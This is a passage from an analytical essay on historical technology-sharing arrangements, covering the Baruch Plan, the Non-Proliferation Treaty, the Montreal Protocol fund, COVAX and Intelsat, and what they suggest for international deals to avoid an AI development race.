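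This plan would have shared power in the fullest sense, but the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working, and until then it would be the only country that had any. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and adding enforcement afterwards, with the veto intact. Each side wanted the other to give up its protection first, which is the commitment problem again. American officials worried about Soviet troops in Europe and never considered changing the Authority or the order of the stages.

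A better offer might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers, which show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. In November 1946, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov publicly condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

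In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, abstained, as did Poland. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, concludes that radical schemes like this can win broad support. But most of the support for this plan came from countries with no bomb programme to give up.

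### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, after the Soviet Union had also tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". In the speech, *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), he proposed that governments contribute uranium and other nuclear materials to a bank run by a new international agency. Its experts would use the material in farming, medicine and, above all, generating electricity for countries short of power.

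Baruch had offered to give up the American bomb, but only in exchange for a great deal. Eisenhower's offer was much smaller and asked for almost nothing in return. No country would have to renounce weapons, and he presented it as a great virtue of the plan that work could begin before any agreement on worldwide inspection. He hoped the contributions would start to shrink the world's stockpiles, but the American stockpile grew from a little over a thousand warheads in 1953 to more than 30,000 by the mid-1960s.

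The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but countries shared much of the technology directly with each other. An American official told a conference on the new agency that the United States had already negotiated cooperation agreements with 39 nations, according to a document in an archive run by ICAAD, a human rights group. The recipients generally promised to use what they received for peaceful purposes. India's 1974 test of a nuclear device showed that such a promise might do little to restrain a country. India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

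### The treaty bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tied the sharing of nuclear technology to a promise not to build weapons. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out different terms for two groups of countries. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons but promised not to help anyone else acquire them. The rest promised not to make or acquire any, and to let the IAEA check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under Article IV, all parties kept the right to nuclear energy and agreed to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article VI committed the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but set no deadline.

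*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the superpowers added Article IV to their original plan. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries, including American and Soviet allies, refused to accept permanent second-class status without getting something in return. In 1958, American intelligence had judged some of these countries capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967 and added guarantees on civilian technology. The UN General Assembly approved the revised draft the following June.

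The historian Dane Swango doubts that this was a trade. Swango argues that when the treaty was ready in 1968, the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that other countries would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help, whatever American officials intended. Both accounts can be true, and the arrangement became more like a trade over time. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join the treaty.

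A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. This weakens the promise not to build nuclear weapons, but it also means that the countries without them never gave up the option of building them. Stafford and Trager think this option helps sustain such a bargain.

### Why shared knowledge can hold where cash fails

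The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, working towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the contest for good. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings an immediate benefit. The states split the benefit of what both know, and the leader gets all the benefit of what only it knows. Each discovery at the frontier also has some chance of being the breakthrough, so nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. Once a state makes the breakthrough, it gains and its rival loses in every later period.

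In the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the race restarts permanently. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without doing the research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting, and the laggard receives only methods that the leader has already tried.

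Suppose the leader pays cash instead. The laggard stops its research but learns nothing, so the gap grows with every discovery the leader makes. If the laggard would give up the race unpaid once it was five discoveries behind, the leader has no reason to keep paying at that point. A laggard that is four behind expects this, so it resumes research while it still has some chance. The leader expects that and stops paying earlier. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, back to the start, so the two never make the deal.

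Shared knowledge avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind. Its threat to resume the race is as credible in the tenth period as in the first, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word. Letting the laggard use a product through a monitored connection would probably work more like cash, since the laggard would learn little about how to build the product.

Cash sometimes works in the model. If discoveries are rare, the payments last long enough that the laggard is content to take them, and in some cases cash works where sharing technology doesn't. Sharing has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. Discoveries in AI are coming quickly in 2026, but developers who expect AGI within a few years would not accept that the breakthrough is far away.

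### A gap neither too small nor too large

In the model, a large lead can prevent a race if each discovery is worth little by itself, because a laggard that has fallen far enough behind stops trying, with or without a deal. When discoveries are worth more, even a laggard with no hope of winning keeps doing research for the immediate benefits. Rivals competing for a large enough prize can then avoid a race only if the gap between them is "neither too large nor too small", according to the abstract of *The IAEA Solution*.

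One of the paper's numerical examples shows why. Each period of research reduces a state's payoff by 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, which is worth 0.9 in every later period. Each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The winner then gains 1 a period, and the loser loses 4. Accidents reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 a period for every state doing research. A payoff one period away is worth 5% less than the same payoff today. The table gives the value of each choice under these assumptions, leaving out income that a state would receive either way.

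| Gap in discoveries | Laggard takes the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader keeps its discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 37.2 | 33.9 | Race, because the laggard refuses |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 37.2 | 36.3 | The deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 37.2 | 37.7 | Race, because the leader refuses |

Both sides gain from the deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. A laggard three behind would accept, but the leader is then so likely to win anyway that it prefers not to share its discoveries.

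The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. If the loser loses 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer wants it. Even when it is only one discovery ahead, the leader gets 38.4 by keeping its discovery and 37.2 by sharing. Guaranteeing the loser an income could therefore remove the leader's reason to share technology, because it makes defeat less frightening for both sides.

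If discoveries are valuable enough, no gap prevents a race. That may be the most worrying result for AI, because each new generation of models already earns a lot of money.

The possibility of cheating does not always prevent a deal. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that can do research in secret but can't make much use of the results without being detected. In some cases the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, never makes the deal. In others, the laggard has no reason to cheat even though nobody is checking, because the cost and the risk of an accident outweigh its small chance of winning. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the deal can still survive if it hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule. However, a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to hand over, which looks the same as cheating.

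The laggard has to agree to lose, which is the hardest part of the deal to imagine in practice. It receives useful technology, but the leader makes the breakthrough, and the loser's payoff falls from then on. A middle-sized country might accept this from an ally, but it is a lot to ask of a superpower. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which Trager co-wrote later, finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Dennis and colleagues' warning about narrowing the gap also applies here. In the related model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

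Stafford and Trager see the treaty as an example of their middle range. In their account, the superpowers made concessions because several countries were close to a bomb, and most countries accepted because they were not too close to one. This fits India and Israel, which were close and never signed. But West Germany and Japan had at least as much industrial capacity as India, and they did sign. Both were under American military protection, which the model leaves out.

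### Did the help spread the bomb?

In 1963, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. About forty countries have since become capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Several statistical studies suggest that nuclear assistance made the spread of weapons more likely, even though the small number of nuclear-armed states looks like a success for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

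In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that civilian nuclear cooperation makes countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying reactors for research and electricity. Such help can aid a weapons programme because reactors make plutonium and trained physicists can move to weapons work. His data, also described in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009), cover more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Stafford and Trager cite a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that reached a similar conclusion about the IAEA's technical cooperation programme.

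Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied only "sensitive assistance", which he defines as helping a country design or build a weapon, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping with plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The definition excludes ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 (5,901 country-years). After accounting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, he found that sensitive assistance raised a country's yearly risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise be. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

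These estimates rest on very few cases. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. Kroenig's standard errors imply that the true multiple could plausibly be from about 2 to 28. The result held when he removed each of the three countries in turn. The individual histories also support it. In 1958, for example, Israel had a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

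Most of the twelve recipients Kroenig lists, including Japan, Brazil, Algeria and Libya, have not built a bomb. North Korea tested one in 2006 after receiving help from Pakistan.

Kroenig was also one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). If the danger comes mainly from enrichment and plutonium plants, a supplier can offer power stations and withhold those plants. But if Fuhrmann is right that no assistance is "proliferation-proof", the treaty's central trade carries a risk however carefully suppliers choose. Nicholas Miller argues the opposite in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. He accepts that an energy programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also attracts attention that makes a secret weapons project easier to detect, and that a country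 that depends on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

### Assistance, alliances, inspections and pressure

All these results are hard to interpret because suppliers don't hand out nuclear help at random. A government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Kroenig found in earlier research that states tend to give sensitive help to countries that share an enemy with them, and a country with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb. To reduce this problem, Kroenig compared recipients with similar countries that received no help, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But he could match countries only on things he could measure, such as income and rivalries, and nobody can directly measure how much a government wants a bomb.

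In his results, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state is also associated with about an 83% lower risk of acquiring nuclear weapons, and a long-running rivalry with a risk about eleven times as high. Both estimates are only weakly significant, and neither effect is distinguishable from zero among countries that already had weapons programmes. Industrial capacity is the strongest predictor. Countries that made their own steel and had large electricity supplies were about thirty times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as those that did not.

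Kroenig didn't include treaty membership, inspections or sanctions in his analysis. Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann found countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. That might mean that the treaty works, or that countries with no interest in the bomb are the ones that join.

Individual cases are no easier to interpret. Stafford and Trager say civilian assistance helped persuade Egypt to forgo nuclear weapons. Kroenig uses Egypt to show that states fail to get the bomb when nobody helps them, although his table lists French help to Egypt with plutonium extraction in 1980. In 1975 and 1976, the United States got South Korea to cancel its purchase of a plutonium plant from France by threatening both the supply of civilian reactors and the military alliance. The offer of reactors mattered partly because the United States could withdraw it, and it came with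 a guarantee of protection that the United States could also withdraw.

Ukraine shows the risk a country takes when it gives up its threat to rearm. It inherited a large Soviet arsenal in 1991, although Russia kept control of the launch codes. By 1996, it had sent all the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American money and assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. The fuel and money arrived, but Russia broke its assurance by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukraine had no warheads to take back.

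The evidence suggests that offering nuclear technology can help persuade countries undecided about the bomb not to build it, provided the supplier can inspect what they do and cut them off. Security guarantees probably mattered at least as much for the countries most capable of building one. None of this slowed the race between the superpowers, because the treaty left both free to keep building weapons.

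### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

The superpowers did occasionally share technology with each other. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States gave the Soviet Union some basic methods for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure, which made an accident less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful. In 1983, Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. He later made the Soviet Union a far more ambitious offer. When he met its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985, he promised to share the programme's results and suggested that each country open its laboratories to the other's scientists. The following July, he proposed a treaty that would require either side to offer a plan for sharing its missile defences before deploying them.

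Reagan reasoned, much as Eric Drexler does about AI and stable defence, that if both sides had a shield, neither would need to fear the other and both could safely give up their missiles. He seems to have meant his offer to share the technology, but Gorbachev didn't believe him. When they met again in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev pointed out that the United States would not even sell his country oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery, so it seemed absurd to expect the Americans to hand over their most advanced military technology.

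Gorbachev also doubted the offer because the shield did not exist yet, and Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before there was anything to share. Until it was shared, an American shield would also be dangerous. It might not stop a full Soviet attack, but it might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, which would make such a strike more tempting. Gorbachev therefore wanted to confine the research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left Reykjavik without an agreement, although they had come close to agreeing to abolish all their ballistic missiles.

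In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence as a condition for a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles. Some Soviet scientists had argued that an American missile shield would be easy to overwhelm or evade, so the Soviet Union could safely let the research continue. That December, he and Reagan signed a treaty banning all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from each country at the other's bases to confirm it. Each side gave up weapons that threatened the other, and neither received technology or money in return.

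## Two promises to share: the ozone fund and Covid vaccines

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries later offered poorer ones money and technology to join the agreement, and they largely paid. In 2020, governments and health agencies set up COVAX, a scheme to share Covid vaccines among all countries. By the end of 2021, it had delivered less than half the doses it had planned.

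### Why China and India stayed out

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that harms living things. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy it. The Montreal Protocol required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries that used less than 300 grams per person a year got ten extra years to comply and a loose promise of help with replacement technology.

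China and India refused to sign the Montreal Protocol. Pfluger (2010) points out in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs, so both governments thought rich countries should pay to fix the problem. Both had also invested in the industry, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. A Chinese environmental official accepted that ozone loss would hurt China most, since a fifth of humanity lived there, but said the country would keep making CFCs because the pull of modernization was too strong. India also worried about having to buy substitutes that only Western companies could make.

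Their refusal gave them bargaining power. The two countries used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs, but their demand was growing fast. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four followed the treaty's rules. Rich countries could have stopped using CFCs entirely and still lost much of the ozone layer.

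### What the fund paid for

In London in June 1990, the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 but kept the ten-year delay for developing countries. They also created the Multilateral Fund to cover the "incremental costs" of complying. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $3 million on new equipment anyway, and equipment that avoided CFCs cost $4 million, the fund would pay the extra $1 million.

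The fund was to have up to $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers signed up. Seven donor countries and seven developing countries sat on the committee that ran the fund, so the recipients had a say in how it spent the money.

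The last big argument in London was over technology. India wanted a guarantee that it would get the substitutes, while Western governments said they could not force companies to hand over their patents. In the final wording, rich countries committed to help transfer the best available substitutes on fair terms, and the parties acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. India's and China's delegates then said they would recommend joining. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* dates China's accession to 14 June 1991 and India's to 19 June 1992.

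The payments were slower than India had hoped. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* reported in 1995 that India had received just over $10 million, when it expected its phase-out to cost the fund about $2 billion. But by about 1997, the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in more than 100 countries, with China the largest recipient and India the second largest, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*. It had paid out about $900 million by the time developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*.

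This order of events largely solved the recipients' commitment problem. They received years of payments before the first limit on them took effect, and if the money had stopped, they would still have had their CFC factories. The donors had to trust the recipients to close those factories later, but they could pay project by project and stop if nothing changed. The donors also wanted the factories closed because they too would benefit, so their reason to pay didn't weaken over time.

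### Money, trade and cheap substitutes

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from them, and later had to stop selling them CFCs and buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

An invented example shows why it is hard to say whether the money or the trade penalty did more. Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country 10, and the resulting protection of the ozone layer is worth 3 to it. Staying out would cost it 4 in lost trade, and it expects the fund to pay it 5 if it joins. Joining is worth 7 with the trade penalty alone and 8 with the payment alone, both less than the cost of 10. With both, joining is worth 12, so the country joins. If better substitutes reduce the cost to 6, either one is enough.

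Pfluger considers the payments the main reason China and India joined, though the threat to trade also influenced them. The timing supports this view, because the treaty included trade restrictions from the start, yet both countries stayed out until rich countries offered money. But the trade threat was also growing. By mid-1990, members accounted for more than 90% of the production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals, so outsiders would soon have had few countries left to trade with.

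The two incentives also affected different businesses. China's refrigerator makers exported much of what they made and needed to keep selling to countries in the treaty. Its foam makers sold mostly at home, so they had little reason to change until the fund paid them to.

Cheap substitutes may have mattered more worldwide than either incentive. World production of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by 71% between 1986 and the mid-1990s. Developing countries faced no limits yet, so most of this fall must have happened in industrialized countries, which could not draw on the fund. They cut production because their governments required it and their companies had found other chemicals that worked. Substitutes also kept the fund's costs low. Its first budget was at most $80 million a year, which was little for the world's richest countries to pay.

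### COVAX and the vaccine shortage

COVAX was a pool through which countries could buy vaccines together. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, ran it with the World Health Organization (WHO) and CEPI, which funds vaccine research. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those going to poorer members. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate about a fifth of the people in participating countries.

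In 2020, nobody knew which vaccines would work, so a share in a pool of many vaccines was useful insurance even for a rich country. An early windfall clause may appeal to AI companies for the same reason, since they don't know which of them will win the race. But rich governments also made their own deals with manufacturers. By mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a vaccine, countries with about 14% of the world's people had reserved roughly half of the doses in known advance purchases. The Jordan Times' *Covax eyes vaccines for just 20% of people in poor nations* reports that some of these countries had bought more than they needed. COVAX had to raise money from donors before it could place large orders, which put it further back in the queue.

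COVAX also relied on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, for more than half of its doses, according to Scientific American. When a devastating wave of Covid hit India in spring 2021, the government restricted exports to keep the institute's vaccines for Indians. The institute was supposed to supply COVAX with more than a billion doses that year. By September, it had exported only 20 million to COVAX, according to The Conversation's *Covax misses its 2021 delivery target*. At that point, low-income countries had given about 3 doses per 100 people, and high-income countries had given more than 120.

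COVAX lowered its 2021 forecast as the shortage continued. In January, it said it was on track to deliver two billion doses. By June it expected 1.9 billion, and by September 1.425 billion, according to Devex's *COVAX reduces end-of-year forecast figures*. Gavi's *COVAX* lists export restrictions first among the reasons. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca also had trouble increasing production. COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until mid-January 2022.

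### Why the vaccine promise failed

Promising to share vaccines cost governments money in 2020, but keeping the promise in 2021 meant asking their own citizens to wait while people were dying. Suppose a government has 10 million doses in March and will get another 10 million in June. If it sends half of the March doses abroad and gets them back in June, it ends up with the same number of doses. But five million of its own people go without protection for three months, and unlike the people abroad who receive the doses, they can vote in its elections.

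Donors to the ozone fund could make up a late payment the next year, but a vaccine that arrives a year late can't help someone who has already died. COVAX therefore needed governments to share doses early, when sharing was hardest. Governments gave more once their own supplies were secure, and by September 2021 COVAX was relying increasingly on surplus doses donated by rich countries.

A company that wants to keep its promise to share may also be unable to if its government needs the product. COVAX had an agreement with the Serum Institute, but the Indian government controlled vaccine exports and restricted them.

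Everyone could also see that COVAX was short of doses, but this did little to help it. The ozone treaty's members reported how much they produced and used of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and a committee dealt with countries that broke the rules. COVAX could count doses just as easily, but it had no way to penalize a government that bought too many or stopped exports.

### A contract before the next pandemic

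Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to try to do better next time. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of its "real time production" of vaccines, treatments and tests (The World and Japan Database, 2025), so poorer countries would not have to wait for leftover supplies. Under a binding contract, the manufacturer would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices.

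In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. They can't ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which will set out the details. In May 2026, they gave themselves another year to finish it, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) lists May 2027 as the new target. A ninth round of talks in November ended without a deal.

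The main dispute is over what manufacturers must promise, and when. African countries want to keep control of their samples and data and release them only to manufacturers that have already signed contracts to share the results. More than 80 countries, mainly from the Africa Group and a 33-member alliance called the Group for Equity, proposed standard contracts in December 2025. They remember sharing virus samples promptly during the Covid pandemic and then waiting for vaccines. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria's delegate warned in November 2026 against "access by design and benefit by convenience".

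The European Union prefers a looser system that would include existing open databases and offer several kinds of access. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls the developing countries' approach "transactional" and says ideology is blocking the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Indonesia replied on behalf of the Group for Equity that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has committed to.

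The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) notes that both proposals include binding contracts. But the EU and other industrialized countries don't want the full obligations to apply to everyone from the earliest stages of research. They argue that this could slow the search for vaccines, burden small companies and lead scientists to get their data elsewhere.

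In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), James Love, who works on access to medicines at the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, makes a more basic criticism of the developing countries' strategy. He argues that withholding samples gives them little leverage, because a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen elsewhere and it may be impossible to prove which data a company used. Pakistan's delegate answers that a pathogen may be available somewhere and still be hard to get quickly and lawfully. Love would have governments impose the duty to share when they approve or buy a vaccine. This would be easier to enforce, but a government that refused to approve a vaccine during a pandemic would hurt its own people, so it would have to set the conditions beforehand and be willing to fine companies that broke them.

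Neither approach fully solves the problem that India's restrictions exposed. The contracts would bind manufacturers, but the agreement only asks governments to keep emergency trade measures "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary". A government could still stop exports and argue that its measure fit this description. The United States, home to several leading vaccine makers, won't be bound by the agreement, as BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* notes.

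### Is AI more like money or like vaccines?

The ozone fund and COVAX differed in at least four ways that bear on AI.

| | Ozone fund | COVAX |
|---|---|---|
| When recipients were paid | In stages, starting years before their own limits took effect | After vaccines succeeded |
| Verification | Members reported production and use, and a committee reviewed violations | The shortfall was visible, but COVAX could not punish anyone |
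| Penalty for not cooperating | Loss of trade with members | None |
| Scarcity at delivery | Money was available and substitutes were spreading | Doses were extremely scarce |

Shared AI profits would be most like the ozone fund. A company or government could pay them in stages, starting before anyone reaches AGI, and stop if the recipient broke the deal. The main difficulty is that the largest profits don't exist yet.

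Access to AI is harder to classify. A trained model costs little to copy, much like the formula for a CFC substitute. But running it takes electricity and computing power, and computing power is more like a vaccine dose, because chip time used for one person isn't available to anyone else.

Suppose a leading country promises its partners a fifth of its computing power. As long as AI is an ordinary product, keeping this promise costs the leader some sales. If AI then starts to automate AI research and a rival is three months behind, that fifth might decide who wins. The leader's government would face the same kind of pressure as India's did in 2021. Because the data centres would be on its territory, it could order companies to stop serving foreign customers, whatever their contracts required.

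Recipients could protect themselves by insisting that chips be installed in their own countries before the shortage begins, much as the ozone fund paid early. But a large stock of AI chips might give a laggard a military advantage over the leader, whereas equipment for making CFC-free refrigerators gave China and India no such advantage over the donors. As with nuclear assistance, the leader would need a way to check how the recipient used the chips.

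An AI laggard does resemble China and India in 1990 in one important way: it could cause a disaster that harms everyone if it keeps racing. The leader therefore has a lasting reason to pay it to stop. Members of an AI agreement could also refuse to sell chips to outsiders, but this would work well only if they controlled most of the supply, as the ozone treaty's members controlled most of the trade in CFCs.

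The biggest obstacle may be that AGI has no substitute. Refrigerators can keep food cold without CFCs, so China could give up CFCs and still modernize. No other technology would give a country the same wealth and power as AGI, so a country that stopped racing to build it would probably want far more in return than the cost of new factory equipment.

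## Intelsat: one jointly owned satellite system instead of several rivals

A country that stops racing may want part-ownership of the winning technology, which the ozone fund never needed to offer. In 1964, the United States was far ahead in communications satellites, and it offered its allies such a stake. Together they founded Intelsat, an international organization that owned and ran the first global satellite network. Members paid for the system, earned a return on it and voted on how to run it. Two researchers have since proposed building AGI the same way.

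### Why the leader shared

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in April 1961. Two days later, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a moon landing and a global communications satellite system, a field in which the country already led.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, finds three American motives for creating Intelsat. Kennedy's government wanted to win a quick victory in space, to reach developing countries and keep them from turning communist, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly. AT&T planned to use satellites that moved across the sky, which needed expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic ran between the United States and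 Europe. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because they needed simpler ground stations that poorer countries could afford.

In 1962, Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with other countries. According to a position paper from early 1964, reproduced in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, American negotiators wanted one global system instead of several competing ones, wanted it soon, and wanted it to reflect "US political and technological leadership". They thought their bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the first few years, while only the United States could offer both the rockets and the satellites. They expected the Europeans to let Comsat run the early system only in return for assurances about who would control the later one.

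European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight. The countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress created Comsat.

### Who owned it and who decided

Each member had a quota, which set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists quotas of 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, 6.1% each for France and West Germany, 3.75% for Canada, 2.75% for Australia and 2% for Japan. Of the estimated $200 million cost, Comsat owed $122 million and Britain $16.8 million. Negotiators based the quotas on expected telephone traffic, including long-distance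 domestic calls such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which raised the American figure.

Users paid for satellite time at rates meant to cover costs plus a return on capital, and the members shared that return in proportion to their quotas. Britain therefore earned a little from calls between New York and Tokyo.

The governing committee tried to decide everything unanimously, and usually did. If it couldn't, a simple majority was enough for routine matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans needed some European support. But for several of these decisions the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after sixty days of deadlock, so the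 Europeans could only delay the Americans on those matters. Since all the allies together had only 39% of the votes, they could never pass anything the United States opposed. New members could take at most 17% between them, which kept the American share above 50.6%.

The agreement also let members use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, as long as they used them for the joint system. It excluded rockets and launches. The United States thus shared income, service and a good deal of satellite know-how, but kept launch technology, the one capability that would have let a partner leave and build a rival.

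Intelsat was also supposed to benefit its members' industries. When bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, it would try to award contracts in rough proportion to members' quotas. This helped less than the Europeans had hoped, because American companies had a long head start and usually made the better bid. By 1972, the United States provided about 52% of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92% of its money there.

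The Pentagon nearly spoiled the arrangement by proposing to share the satellites. Sweden and Austria reportedly replied that they could not join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. The United States ended up with a separate military network, so it never had to give its partners a say over military communications. Separating civilian and military uses would be much harder in a joint AGI project, because the same model can write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack.

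### Trading later control for an early start

The interim agreement committed its signatories to negotiate a permanent one. Talks began in 1969 and produced the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in February 1973. It tied each member's investment share to its actual use of the satellites and weakened American control.

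| | Interim agreement (1964) | Permanent agreement (1971) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, and always above 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 points in some deadlocks | Two thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all but three of the governors |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own executive |
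| Comparable bids for contracts | Spread by quota | Awarded to encourage worldwide competition |
| Separate satellite systems | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Possible after consulting Intelsat |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but it could no longer stop a decision that all but three of the roughly twenty governors supported. To be sure of blocking a decision, it needed three other governors on its side.

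American negotiators had expected their influence to shrink. They cared most about the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite, and they got the satellite they wanted while they still had a majority. The system covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing and before American influence shrank.

### Did sharing reduce rivalry?

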